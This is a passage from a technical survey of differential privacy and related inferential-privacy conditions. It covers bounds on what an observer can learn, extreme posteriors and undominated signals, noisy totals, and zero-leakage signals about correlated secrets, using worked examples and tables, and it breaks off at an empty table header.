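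The counterfactual guarantee is also weaker with normal noise. Suppose all 100 people in a group, including Jessie, are Hispanic, but an attacker is certain that the other 99 are not and gives Jessie a 1 per cent chance of being Hispanic. The published count, with noise of standard deviation 1, is 101.3. The attacker believes the true count must be 0 or 1. Both are very far from 101.3, but a true count of 1 makes the published count so much more likely than 0 does that the attacker becomes practically certain Jessie is Hispanic. With her record replaced, the attacker's probability would have stayed at 1 per cent. Under strict ε-differential privacy the two posteriors would differ by at most a factor of e^ε, even for this attacker. For the concentrated version, Kifer and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker's prior is correct, and prove that the ratio of the two posteriors for the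 true record reaches e^ε with probability at most e^(−(ε−ρ)²/(4ρ)), for any ε above ρ. At ρ = 0.11 the ratio reaches e at most 17 per cent of the time. At ρ = 2.63 the formula guarantees only that it reaches e^8, about 3,000, at most 6 per cent of the time.

Finally, the calculations leave out the numbers the Bureau published exactly, including each state's total population and the number of housing units in every area.

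### Numerical bounds on the ratio

For agencies that prefer to work with posterior-to-prior ratios, Bailie and Gong derive limits on the ratio for a given ε under strict differential privacy. The limits hold for practically any prior and any model of the data, and the paper shows that no tighter ones hold in general. They therefore have to cover a database of n people with identical records, where the ratio can approach e^(nε) if the secret those people share is rare enough.

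Zeki Kazan and Reiter (2024) get usable numbers by looking at one person's participation and attributes under the add-or-remove-one relation. Let p be the observer's probability that Ruth took part, and c the probability that she has diabetes if she did. Removing her record is one step, and changing her diagnosis is two, a removal and an addition. For an observer to whom the other records carry no information about hers, the probability that she took part and has diabetes can grow by a factor of at most

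1 / (pc + (1 − p) · e^−ε + p(1 − c) · e^(−2ε)).

The bound on the posterior-to-prior ratio depends on whether her participation, her diagnosis or both are in doubt, even when ε and the prior for the whole event are fixed. With ε = 1 and a prior of 0.1 that she took part and has the diagnosis, the ratio is at most 2.32 if the diagnosis is certain and only her participation is in doubt (p = 0.1, c = 1), 2.96 if both are in doubt (p = 0.5, c = 0.2), and 4.51 if she certainly took part (p = 1, c = 0.1).

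Kazan and Reiter use such bounds in reverse, deriving ε from the risk an agency would accept at each level of prior risk. An agency that tolerates a tripling of the probability that Ruth took part could set ε as high as 1.35 if it were concerned only about observers with a prior of 0.1, or 3.04 for a prior of 0.3. At priors of one third or more, the probability cannot more than triple, so any ε is acceptable. As the prior approaches zero, the largest acceptable ε falls to ln 3, or about 1.10.

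Sørensen and colleagues extend the bounds to the replace-one relation and to mechanisms with a positive δ. Their observer again knows all but one of the m participants, who are drawn from a known population of n people, and suspects that Ruth is the remaining one. The bounds are the same as for δ = 0 as long as the output falls outside a *bad region*, the set of outputs that are more than e^ε times as likely under one of two neighbouring databases as under the other.

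With a positive δ, an output can land in such a region. The regions differ from pair to pair, and the observer is comparing Ruth with every other candidate for the last place, so the probabilities add up to a failure rate of at most (n − m) · δ. For 100 participants out of 1,000 people and δ = 0.0001, that bound is 9 per cent, which is too high to be reassuring.

To measure how often the bounds fail, Sørensen and colleagues simulated a population of 100 people, each with a random number between 0 and 1. They drew 90 participants, published every participant's number with normal noise, and computed the observer's ratio exactly, a million times for each of a thousand data sets. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.08, the bounds failed in 0.007 per cent of releases, while the theoretical limit for this noise was about 1.5 per cent. The failure rate fell as ε grew, since the bounds become wider. It rose as the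 number of participants approached 99, where it met the theoretical limit because only one rival candidate remains and there is only one bad region. At δ = 0.95 the failure rate reached 18 per cent.

These values of δ are all very large. Agencies usually choose a δ far below 0.08, but Sørensen and colleagues did not simulate values that small because failures would be too rare to count. Their conclusion that practical guarantees are much stronger than the theory implies is plausible for small δ, but they are extrapolating from one kind of noise and one artificial population.

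### Is the best-informed observer the worst case?

Sørensen and colleagues say their bounds "apply to any adversary". They reason that an observer who knows every participant but one is the most dangerous, so a bound that holds for this observer also holds for everyone who knows less.

This argument fails for twins who always enrol in studies together or not at all. Suppose an observer gives two such twins, Ruth and Omar, a 10 per cent chance of being in a particular study. They are the only two people in the population with a certain gene, and the study publishes the number of participants who have it, with Laplace noise at ε = 1. Replacing one participant changes the count by at most 1, so the release is 1-differentially private. But the true count is either 0 or 2, so a published figure of 2 or more is e² times as likely if the twins took part, which raises the probability that they did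 from 0.1 to 0.45. The posterior-to-prior ratio is 4.51, above the bound of 2.32 for this prior.

The observer who knows all the participants but one learns nothing from the same release. If Omar is on the list, Ruth must be the missing person, so the prior is already 1. If neither twin is on it, the one free place can't hold them both, so the prior is 0. When the twins are in the study, this observer poses the higher absolute risk, a posterior of 1 against 0.45, but the lowest possible relative risk, a ratio of 1. Knowing more makes a posterior more accurate but leaves less for the release to add, and the bounds limit what the release adds.

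The claim does hold for some observers who don't know who any of the participants are. If every set of m participants is equally likely, replacing Ruth in a random data set that includes her with a random outsider gives a random data set that excludes her. Each data set with Ruth therefore has a neighbour without her, and vice versa, so the bound of e^ε on the odds still applies. This matching fails when people enrol together. If ten friends join as a group at ε = 1, the largest possible ratio is 9.996, which means the output can reveal nearly as much as the list of participants would.

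## The most informative signals each condition allows, 2022–2025

The results so far concern how much an observer can learn, given a mechanism or a prior. Economists have instead fixed the privacy condition and looked for signals that are as informative as it permits. If an agency publishes a less informative signal, the signal is less useful and the privacy guarantee is no stronger.

Economists compare signals by the posteriors they produce and the probability of each, ignoring how the outputs are worded. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow made this approach standard in 2011. The clerk from the first section is asked whether Ruth or Omar has diabetes and answers truthfully with probability 3/4. If the observer initially thinks the pair's four states are equally likely, "yes" has probability 0.625 and gives the states 00, 01, 10 and 11 posteriors of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. "No" has probability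 0.375 and gives them posteriors of 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

If one weights each posterior by its probability, the average is the prior. For the state 00, for example, 0.625 × 0.1 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.25. This holds for every signal, and the converse holds too. Take any list of posteriors with weights τ(s) that average to the prior, and let

P(s | i) = τ(s) · posterior_s(i) / prior(i).

For each state i, these probabilities add up to 1 because the posteriors average to the prior, so they define a signal that produces exactly that list. Choosing a signal is therefore equivalent to choosing a list of posteriors that average to the prior, and a privacy condition restricts which posteriors may be on the list.

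### Undominated signals and extreme posteriors

One signal *Blackwell-dominates* another if it is at least as useful to every decision maker, whatever the decision. David Blackwell proved in the 1950s that this holds exactly when the second signal can be produced from the first by adding noise, without looking at the state again. Many pairs of signals can't be ranked this way because each is better for some decision. A permitted signal is *undominated* if no other permitted signal strictly Blackwell-dominates it.

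The clerk's signal satisfies both privacy conditions at e^ε = 3. But the neighbouring-pairs condition also allows a more informative signal, in which the clerk splits "yes" into two answers.

| Answer | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, probably both" | 1/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 9/16 |
| "Yes, probably only one" | 3/16 | 9/16 | 9/16 | 3/16 |
| Total: "yes" | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

In each of the two new rows, changing one person's bit changes the probability by a factor of exactly 3, so the neighbouring-pairs condition still holds. Anyone who ignores the difference between the two answers recovers the old signal. The all-pairs condition doesn't allow the clerk to use the new signal, because "probably both" is nine times as likely in state 11 as in state 00.

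The split was possible because the posterior after "yes" is a mixture of two other permitted posteriors, with weights 0.4 and 0.6. Whenever a posterior is such a mixture, the publisher can split its output in two and give the observer more information. Conversely, if one permitted signal strictly dominates another, some posterior of the weaker signal is a mixture of different posteriors of the stronger one. A permitted signal is therefore undominated exactly when all its posteriors are extreme (not mixtures of other permitted posteriors), apart from any that occur with probability zero. Every other permitted signal is an undominated one with added noise.

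*Information Design for Differential Privacy* (Schmutte and Yoder, 2022) simplifies the choice of a differentially private signal. The permitted posteriors form a flat-sided solid with finitely many corners, so a publisher who wants to serve the users of the data needs to consider only the corners. Schmutte and Yoder also point out that the publisher must choose the signal before seeing the data. A publisher who saw the data first could choose a signal that always prints the true database. This signal would satisfy differential privacy at ε = 0, because its output does not depend on its input, yet it would reveal everything.

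### Sorting the states into levels

Xu and Zhao describe the corners for any choice of protected pairs. To build one, sort the states into ordered levels, at least two of them, in a way that meets two requirements:

- The two states in a protected pair are always in the same level or in adjacent levels.
- One can get from any state to any other through protected pairs whose two states are in adjacent levels.

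Then multiply each state's prior probability by e^ε for every level it is up, and rescale the results to add up to 1. If state i is in level l(i), then

posterior(i) = e^(l(i)·ε) · prior(i) / Σ_j e^(l(j)·ε) · prior(j).

Xu and Zhao prove that for ε > 0 every extreme posterior has this form and that every such sorting gives one. (Their introduction makes the weight l times the prior, but the formula in their theorem correctly has e^(lε).)

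The first requirement is the privacy condition itself, since a protected pair two levels apart would have an odds ratio of e^(2ε). The clerk's "yes" shows why the second is necessary. It puts 00 in the lower level and the other three states in the upper one. Under the neighbouring-pairs condition, the state 11 is linked only to 01 and 10, which are in its own level. Its weight can therefore rise to 9 or fall to 1 while 00 stays at 1 and the other two stay at 3. These two extremes are the two answers in the table.

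To see why the corners must have this form, suppose there are J states. Since probabilities add up to 1, J − 1 numbers fix a posterior, and at a corner J − 1 independent privacy bounds hold with equality. Draw a line between the two states of each such bound. The lines cannot form a loop, because the last equality in a loop would follow from the others. J − 1 lines without a loop connect all J states. Starting anywhere, follow the lines and go up or down one level whenever the ratio of posterior to prior rises or falls by a factor of e^ε. This gives every state a level. For a protected pair without a line, the odds ratio is also a whole power of e^ε, and the condition allows only e^−ε, 1 and e^ε, so the two states are in the same level or in adjacent ones. ∎

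### All pairs: two levels

When every pair is protected, no two states can be more than one level apart, so there are exactly two levels. Any split of the states into a non-empty lower group and a non-empty upper group works, because every state in one forms a protected pair with every state in the other. With k states there are 2^k − 2 such splits.

Xu and Zhao state this as a corollary that needs two corrections. They write that a signal is inferentially private if and only if its posteriors have the two-level form, but this describes only the undominated signals. A signal that reveals nothing is also private, and its posterior is the prior. The formula also has the posterior on both sides, but the right-hand side should have the prior. As printed, for ε > 0, the formula holds only for posteriors that rule out one of the two groups entirely, and no private signal can produce those.

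The two-level result is older than the economists' work. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2014), in *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy*, studied a single record, for which the two conditions coincide. They showed that the best signal for a wide range of statistical purposes gives each output only two different probabilities, one e^ε times the other. Amorino and Gloter (2025), in *Factorization by extremal privacy mechanisms*, have a short proof that every private signal is such a signal with noise added:

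1. Take any output, and divide its probabilities in the k states by the smallest of them. This gives k numbers between 1 and e^ε, which are the coordinates of a point in a k-dimensional box.
2. At each corner of the box, every coordinate is either 1 or e^ε. Every point of the box is a mixture of corners.
3. Replace the output with one output for each corner, with probabilities in proportion to the mixture. Corners shared by several of the original outputs can be merged.
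4. To get the original signal back, look at which corner came up and draw one of the original outputs at random. This step does not use the state. ∎

Most of their work extends the result to continuous data. Xu and Zhao's companion paper also covers infinitely many states and applies the result to secrets that are only correlated with the released data.

There are many two-level signals, and the best one depends on the purpose. Suppose an analyst wants to know which of two distributions people's values come from, and each person randomises one value. Kairouz and colleagues prove that at small enough ε each person should report only which distribution makes their value likelier, giving the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At large enough ε each person should report the value itself by *randomised response*, which is e^ε times as likely to name the right value as any given wrong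 one. Between these extremes the best signal can be more complicated. In simulations with 100 random pairs of distributions, the better of these two signals always achieved at least 70 per cent of the optimum for distributions over six values, and at least 55 per cent over twelve.

### Neighbouring pairs: more levels, fewer corners

Any two databases with K components are at most K steps apart. A path from the bottom level to the top can rise only one level per step, so there are at most K + 1 levels. Xu and Zhao show that every number of levels from 2 to K + 1 occurs.

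For Ruth and Omar, K = 2. The table lists all the extreme posteriors when the four states are equally likely and e^ε = 3.

| Condition | Levels | How many | Probabilities of the four states |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | One state above three | 4 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 |
| All pairs | Two states above two | 6 | 3/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 |
| All pairs | Three states above one | 4 | 3/10, 3/10, 3/10, 1/10 |
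| Neighbouring pairs | 00 and 11 above 01 and 10, or the reverse | 2 | 3/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 |
| Neighbouring pairs | One state, its two neighbours below it, the opposite state at the bottom | 4 | 9/16, 3/16, 3/16, 1/16 |

The all-pairs condition is stricter than the neighbouring-pairs condition but has more extreme posteriors, 14 compared with 6. Each posterior consists of four probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in three-dimensional space. The posteriors that each condition allows form a solid, and the extreme posteriors are its corners. The neighbouring-pairs solid has eight faces and six corners, like an octahedron. The all-pairs condition cuts pieces off it, leaving a smaller solid with twelve faces and 14 corners. The two solids share only two corners.

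The shared corners come from *noisy parity*, a signal that indicates whether the two bits match and is correct with probability 3/4. The other four corners of the larger solid come from Ruth and Omar's coin flips.

A signal can be undominated under the all-pairs condition, meaning that no permitted signal is strictly more informative, but dominated under the neighbouring-pairs condition. An example is a signal that contains only Ruth's coin-flip report. Under the neighbouring-pairs condition, the publisher can add Omar's report at the same ε.

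### What the difference is worth

A noisy count of ill people also produces only extreme posteriors under the neighbouring-pairs condition if the noise is *geometric*, the whole-number version of Laplace noise. Geometric noise adds a whole number η to the count with probability proportional to e^(−ε|η|). For Ruth and Omar, noisy counts below 0 become 0 and those above 2 become 2. The table gives an observer's chance of guessing right with each signal. The signals in the last three columns satisfy the neighbouring-pairs condition. The first column gives the highest chance that any all-pairs signal allows for each question.

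| Question | Best all-pairs signal | Coin flips | Noisy count | Noisy parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the whole state? | 0.500 | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| How many of the two are ill? | 0.600 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.563 |
| Do the bits match? | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.750 |

Each neighbouring-pairs signal is best for a different question, so none dominates another. The highest figure in the last three columns of each row is the best that any neighbouring-pairs signal can achieve. The looser condition doesn't help with the third question, because every state whose bits match has neighbours whose bits don't, and vice versa.

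For the first question, the gap between the two conditions widens quickly with more people. Ten bits give 1,024 equally likely states, each with a prior probability of about 0.001. Under the all-pairs condition, each of the other 1,023 states must have at least a third of the weight of the most likely one. The highest possible posterior is therefore 1/(1 + 1023/3), or about 0.003, which randomised response on the whole database reaches. Under the neighbouring-pairs condition, a state k steps from the most likely one may have as little as 3^−k of its weight, so the weights add up to (1 + 1/3)^10. The highest posterior is then (3/4)^10, or about 0.056, which ten coin-flip reports reach.

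### Finding every extreme posterior

Xu and Zhao also give a procedure for listing the extreme posteriors of any graph. It begins with the two-level sortings. To find them, it takes a *spanning tree*, a set of lines in the graph that connects all the states without a loop. It puts one state in the lower level, that state's neighbours in the tree in the upper level, their other neighbours in the lower level, and so on. Each tree gives one sorting and its reverse, and together the trees give every two-level sorting. Different trees often give the same sorting, so a program has to remove duplicates.

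Sortings with more levels come from *unfolding*, which moves a group of states from the second level to a new level below the first. The group can move if none of its states forms a protected pair with a state in the rest of the second level or in the third. For Ruth and Omar, one sorting has 01 and 10 in the lower level and 00 and 11 in the upper. Since 00 and 11 are not neighbours, 00 can move to the bottom, which gives the three levels 00, then 01 and 10, then 11.

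Every sorting with three or more levels comes from a two-level one by repeated unfolding. The proof works in reverse. Folding the bottom level up into the third changes at most the direction of the lines between adjacent levels, so repeated folding reduces any such sorting to two levels, and unfolding then recovers it.

Xu and Zhao write in both their section on two attributes and their conclusion that two attributes allow only two levels. This contradicts their own limit of K + 1, which is three for two attributes, and the three-level posteriors of the coin flips are a counterexample. The algorithm in the two-attribute section lists only the two-level sortings, so for two bits it finds two of the six extreme posteriors. Unfolding its output gives the other four.

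For databases of bits, every sorting into levels comes from unfolding the only two-level sorting, which puts databases with an even number of 1s in one level and those with an odd number in the other. This also makes it possible to count the extreme posteriors. In a spanning tree of lines between adjacent levels, each step changes one bit and moves one level, so a state's level is even or odd according to its number of 1s, up to a fixed shift. Two neighbours must therefore be exactly one level apart.

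Counting the extreme posteriors thus means counting the ways to label each database with a whole number so that neighbours differ by exactly 1, treating labellings that differ by a constant as the same. Galvin (2012), in *On homomorphisms from the Hamming cube to Z*, notes that these labellings match the colourings of the cube with three colours in which neighbours never share a colour. The remainder when a label is divided by 3 gives the colour. Each labelling corresponds to three colourings, one for each colour of the all-zero database, so the number of extreme posteriors is the number of colourings divided by 3. The online encyclopedia of integer sequences (OEIS) lists the numbers of colourings under *Number of 3-colorings of an n-dimensional hypercube*.

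| Bits | States | Extreme posteriors, all pairs | Extreme posteriors, neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 254 | 38 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,534 | 990 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,294 | 395,094 |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | 33,433,683,534 |

Galvin proves that as the number of bits d grows, the number of labellings approaches 2e · 2^(2^(d−1)), where e ≈ 2.718. This is roughly the square root of 2^(2^d) − 2, the number under the all-pairs condition. With ten bits, there are about 10^155 extreme posteriors under the neighbouring-pairs condition and 10^308 under the all-pairs condition.

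Galvin also proves that almost all labellings of a large cube use at most five different numbers. So a typical extreme posterior for a large database has only three, four or five levels, although even ten bits allow eleven. In a typical labelling, nearly all the databases with an even number of 1s share one level, and each database with an odd number of 1s is above or below it almost at random, or the same pattern holds with even and odd swapped. A noisy count, which sorts the databases by how many people are ill, is very unusual.

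Schmutte and Yoder show that the best signal for a given decision needs no more outputs than there are states. Finding that signal among the many candidates is hard, and Xu and Zhao leave open which undominated signal is best for a particular decision.

### Adding noise to a total

Agencies usually compute a statistic and add noise to it. Schmutte and Yoder prove that this can waste information when the statistic is a total and a record can have more than two values. Suppose a database lists whether each of two households has 0, 1 or 2 children under four. A total of 2 can come from the databases 02, 20 and 11. The first two are neighbours of 00, but 11 is two steps away, so a signal that uses the whole database may change the odds of 11 against 00 by a factor of up to e^(2ε). A noisy total has the same distribution for 11 as for 02, so it can change the odds of either against 00 by a factor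 of at most e^ε.

In one example, a school district wants to predict the number of children under four in 100 households, using a distribution of household records from Athens-Clarke County in Georgia. The privacy parameter is ε = 1, and the district's loss is the square of its error.

| What the district sees | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| No statistic | 15.3 |
| The total with geometric noise | 5.09 |
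| The total with the best possible noise | 4.95 |
| The best signal that uses the whole database | 3.78 |

The first figure is the variance of the total under the paper's distribution, and the other figures come from the paper. Changing the shape of the noise gains only 3 per cent, while using the whole database gains 26 per cent at the same ε.

This loss disappears if the records are yes-or-no answers and the prior treats the households as interchangeable. All databases with the same count are then rearrangements of one another, and a noisy count is as good as any signal for decisions that depend only on the count. Geometric noise is the best noise whenever a higher count calls for a higher action, such as buying more school buses. It is not the best for deciding whether Ruth's and Omar's bits match, because a count of 1 calls for one answer and counts of 0 and 2 call for the other. Noisy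 parity gives the right answer with probability 0.75, compared with 0.667 for a count with geometric noise.

### When the publisher wants something else

Extreme posteriors are enough for a publisher who wants to help the people who use the data. But *Differentially Private Bayesian Persuasion* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) considers a publisher with its own aims. In its example, a platform sells an advertising slot that one web user will see. The platform knows whether the user is a target customer and wants to sell in either case. The advertiser buys if the probability that the user is a target is at least 50 per cent, and the prior probability is just under 47.5 per cent.

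With no privacy condition, the platform could reveal whether each user is a target, but it would then sell only 47.5 per cent of the time. It sells more by recommending a purchase for every target, and for other users just often enough that the advertiser's posterior after a recommendation is exactly 50 per cent. The advertiser then buys about 95 per cent of the time. This signal is far less informative than full revelation, and a posterior of 50 per cent is not extreme.

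Differential privacy at ε = 0.1 prevents the platform from making any sales, because the posterior stays just below 50 per cent. The looser version with ε = 0.095 and δ = 0.01 lets it sell a little over half the time. More generally, Pan and colleagues prove that for δ up to 0.01 and ε between 0.01 and 1, there is always a prior for which allowing a positive δ raises the platform's chance of a sale by at least 25 percentage points.

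This result depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 47.6 per cent, the strict condition already allows a sale 51 per cent of the time, and the looser version 55 per cent. This result's large gap comes from a prior set just below the point where the strict condition starts to allow any sales. It shows how a fixed limit on the odds interacts with a buyer's sharp cutoff, but it is weak evidence that δ = 0.01 is worth much to a platform in general.

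The strict condition limits each posterior separately, but when δ is positive the condition limits only an average over all the outputs. For neighbouring states i and j, the amount by which posterior(i)/prior(i) exceeds e^ε · posterior(j)/prior(j), counted as zero when it does not, must average at most δ. A posterior can therefore break the ε bound badly if it is rare enough and the other posteriors keep the average within δ. So there is no fixed set of permitted posteriors whose corners can be searched. Pan and colleagues instead attach to each posterior a record of its excess for every neighbouring pair, and require these records to average δ, just as the posteriors must average to the prior.

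## Releasing data that are correlated with a secret, 2021–2025

So far, most signals have carried information about the same state that the privacy condition protects, but often a signal is about one state and the condition protects another. A retailer may want to tell a supplier whether a shopper is likely to buy a product without revealing the shopper's ethnicity, which is correlated with what people buy.

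Suppose half the shoppers belong to group A and half to group B, and the retailer forecasts a purchase for 80 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B. The forecast is "yes" for 60 per cent of shoppers, so a supplier who gets no signal and always guesses "yes" matches it 60 per cent of the time. If the retailer published its forecasts, even with ethnicity deleted from the file, every "yes" would double the odds that the shopper belongs to A, and every "no" would triple the odds of B.

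### A signal that reveals nothing about the secret

*Private Private Information* (He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz, 2021) shows how to publish a signal about a yes-or-no variable without revealing anything about the secret. Let p be the share of "yes" forecasts in the shopper's own group. The retailer publishes a random number, drawn uniformly between 1 − p and 1 if the forecast is "yes" and between 0 and 1 − p if it is "no".

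In group A, the 20 per cent of shoppers with a "no" get numbers spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, and the other 80 per cent get numbers spread evenly between 0.2 and 1. In group B the dividing line is at 0.6. The number is therefore uniform between 0 and 1 in both groups, and its odds ratio for A against B is exactly 1.

| Published number | Probability | Forecast if A | Forecast if B | Chance of "yes" |
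|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | no | no | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 | yes | no | 50% |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.4 | yes | yes | 100% |

The supplier knows the forecast for certain 60 per cent of the time and tosses a coin otherwise, so its guess is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. No signal independent of ethnicity allows a better guess. With such a signal the supplier says "yes" equally often in both groups, but the true rates of "yes" are 40 points apart, so the error rates in the two groups add up to at least 40 points and average at least 20.

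He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz also prove that when the variable has two values, their signal is at least as useful as any other zero-leakage signal for every decision that depends on the variable. An agency could therefore assess job applicants for all employers without knowing how each employer plans to use the assessment.

Because of the protection, the published number carries only 0.57 of the forecast's 0.97 bits of information. The shopper's ethnicity alone carries another 0.12 bits. The remaining 0.28 bits are available only to someone who has both the number and the ethnicity, and that person can work out the forecast exactly.

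The same dependence also lets the supplier infer ethnicity from the forecast. A number between 0.2 and 0.6 means "A and yes, or B and no". If the supplier receives such a number and later learns the forecast from another source, it also learns the shopper's ethnicity for certain, whereas the forecast alone would have changed the odds by a factor of at most 3. Like the hint in Dwork and Naor's proof, the number reveals the secret only when combined with another fact. Zero leakage about a secret is therefore guaranteed only for one release and one prior, and it has the same composition problem as Pufferfish privacy.

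The retailer also has to know each shopper's ethnicity in order to hide it. *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Non-zero Leakage* (2022) treats separately the cases where the publisher can and cannot see the secret. Suppose the retailer sees only the forecast, and publishes some output with probability a after a "yes" and b after a "no". The output then has probability 0.8a + 0.2b in group A and 0.4a + 0.6b in group B. To reveal nothing about ethnicity, these must be equal, which requires a = b, and then the output reveals nothing about the forecast either. *Multi-User Privacy Mechanism Design with Non-zero Leakage* (2022) gives the general rule that a zero-leakage release made from the useful data alone can be informative only if the matrix of probabilities linking useful and private data is not invertible.

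### The quantile signal

Strack and Yang (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Signals*, extend the idea to variables with any number of values. For income, the *quantile signal* publishes a person's rank within their own group, so someone who earns more than 70 per cent of the group gets 0.7. Ranks are uniform in every group, so a rank reveals nothing about the person's group. People who tie each get a random rank from the range they share, which for a yes-or-no variable gives the recipe above.

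Strack and Yang's main example is a bank that must not discriminate by race under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Leaving race out of the data is not enough, because a postcode can be a proxy for it. A strict reading of the law requires the information behind a loan decision to be independent of race. They also cover a milder reading, in which the bank may use information correlated with race as long as the correlation comes through something relevant, such as credit history. The signal is then a person's rank among people with the same race and the same credit history.

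The bank could also shuffle the ranks within a group, for example by publishing q for people in A and 1 − q for people in B, and the result would still be uniform in both groups. Strack and Yang prove that every signal independent of the secret is one of these shuffled quantile signals, possibly with noise added, and that none of the shuffled signals dominates another. With two groups, a shuffle pairs their members, since each output corresponds to one value in A and one in B.

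The best pairing can depend on the decision. One of their examples can be read as the number of items a shopper buys. People in A buy 0 or 1 with equal probability, and people in B buy 1 or 2. The quantile signal pairs 0 in A with 1 in B, and 1 in A with 2 in B. The alternative pairs 1 in A with 1 in B, and 0 in A with 2 in B.

| Supplier's task | Quantile signal | Alternative pairing |
|---|---|---|
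| Predict the number (expected squared error) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Say whether it is exactly 1 (chance of being right) | 50% | 100% |

With three or more values, an agency can't produce one zero-leakage signal that suits everybody. Strack and Yang show that finding the best pairing for a given decision is an *optimal transport* problem, which means finding the best way to match one distribution with another. They also consider a sender with its own aims. For that case, *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) gives a formula that avoids the transport problem and allows for information that is already public. One of its examples is a doctor who wants to influence an insurance company.

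The two papers define "most informative" differently. He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz count only information about the variable of interest, while Strack and Yang count information about the variable and the secret together. If the forecast and the group are independent fair coin tosses, publishing whether they match is useless to the supplier, yet no signal that keeps the group secret dominates it in Strack and Yang's sense.

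### Allowing some leakage

Complete independence between the signal and the secret is a strict requirement, which can be relaxed in several ways. *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Non-zero Leakage* limits the mutual information between the two, which is an average over outputs. Liu (2025), in *Worst-Case Privacy*, objects to averages. If a retailer may not reveal every customer's data, it should not be allowed to reveal the data of a random tenth of customers either, even though this cuts the average leakage by nine tenths.

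Liu therefore requires that a random mixture of two schemes be rated exactly as bad as the worse one, and that a more informative signal never be rated more private. Together these requirements imply a separate limit on each output. If the danger is that somebody guesses the secret, Liu shows that the limit must apply to the odds ratios of pairs of secret values, with a weight for each pair. Equal weights give the all-pairs condition.

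In *Inferentially-Private Private Information* (2025), Wang and colleagues apply that condition to the secret alone and do not limit what an output may reveal about the variable of interest. They assume that this variable has only two values and that everyone knows how it is correlated with the secret. They note that their requirement is Pufferfish privacy with a single prior.

If the secret also has only two values, they prove that one signal is the best for every decision about the variable, and they give a formula for it. It needs at most four outputs. For the shoppers at e^ε = 2, it has three:

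| Output | Probability in A | Probability in B | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.7 | 0.4 | 100% |
| "Unclear" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% |
| "No" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

The retailer replaces "yes" with "unclear" for one in eight "yes" shoppers in A, and "no" with "unclear" for a third of the "no" shoppers in B. A supplier who reads "unclear" as "no" is right 95 per cent of the time.

An output that leaves the forecast uncertain must use the whole privacy allowance, here the ratio of 0.2 to 0.1, because otherwise the retailer could make it more informative. Outputs that settle the forecast may use less. A single best signal exists because the supplier benefits from learning more of the "yes" forecasts in A and more of the "no" forecasts in B, and the retailer can reveal both to the limit at once.

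Under this signal, a supplier who reads "unclear" as "no" turns away 30 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B, compared with 20 and 60 per cent under the plain forecast. Liu finds the same pattern for a credit agency that protects borrowers' demographic attributes. The agency sets a range of rejection rates and adjusts its recommendations only for groups whose rates fall outside it.

For a secret with n > 2 values, Wang and colleagues show that 3n + 1 outputs are enough. They have no formula, but they find the best signal for a given decision by solving a number of linear programs that grows exponentially with n.

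They also used invented probabilities to compute how much a small leak helps. For two equally likely secret values, they compared the best signal at a given ε with the best zero-leakage signal on three measures of usefulness. The gain was up to twofold at ε = ln 3 and up to fivefold at ε = 2 ln 3. Their simplest measure runs from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for certainty. On that measure, "yes" rates of 75 and 25 per cent for the two secret values give the twofold gain. Rates of 90 and 10 per cent give the fivefold gain, with the leak raising the supplier's accuracy from 60 to 100 per cent.

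These multiples have little general meaning. At ε = ln 3, rates of 90 and 10 per cent already give a gain of 3.5, and as the variable becomes nearly identical to the secret, the zero-leakage baseline falls towards zero and the multiple grows without limit. Their theorem that the gain in usefulness can be arbitrarily large also depends on the choice of scale, because its proof multiplies the payoffs by an arbitrarily large number.

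### Two stages

In *Privacy-Constrained Signals*, Xu and Zhao describe every undominated signal for almost any limit on what observers may learn about the secret. The publisher proceeds in two stages:

1. Release a signal that moves beliefs about the secret as far as the limit allows, and that reveals as little as possible about everything else.
2. For each output of the first stage, release a shuffled quantile signal, computed from the beliefs that the first output produced. It adds nothing about the secret.

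The first stage has to reveal as little as possible because the second can only add information. Anything superfluous in the first stage would stay in the final signal, so the method would miss signals without it. A first-stage signal qualifies if no two of its outputs lead to the same belief about the secret but different beliefs about the rest. If two outputs did, the publisher could merge them.

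(Their definition of inferential privacy contains a misprint. It has the posterior odds of the secret on both sides of the inequality, so every signal would pass. The right-hand side should have the prior odds.)

In the shopper example with e^ε = 3, the extreme posteriors for the secret put probability 3/4 on one group and 1/4 on the other. The simplest first stage ignores the forecast and reports the shopper's group, truthfully with probability 3/4. The second stage publishes the number between 0 and 1 from the earlier recipe. The supplier still knows the forecast for certain 60 per cent of the time. When the number lies between 0.2 and 0.6, it can guess the forecast from the reported group and be right 75 per cent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9.

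No permitted signal dominates this one as a source of information about the forecast and the group together, but some reveal more about the forecast alone. At e^ε = 3 the retailer may publish the forecast itself, since a "yes" doubles the odds of A and a "no" triples the odds of B. A different first stage also reaches 100 per cent. The retailer sends a first message only to shoppers with a "yes" forecast, choosing 15/16 of those in A and 5/8 of those in B, and sends everyone else a second message. The first message goes to 75 per cent of A and 25 per cent of B, the largest ratio allowed. Among those who get the second message, 20 per cent in each group have a "yes" forecast. Given the message, the forecast is independent of the group, so the second stage can reveal it in full.

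The table compares the supplier's accuracy under three approaches. I have calculated the last column from Wang and colleagues' formula.

| e^ε | Retailer sees only the forecast | Noisy report of the group, then the number | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
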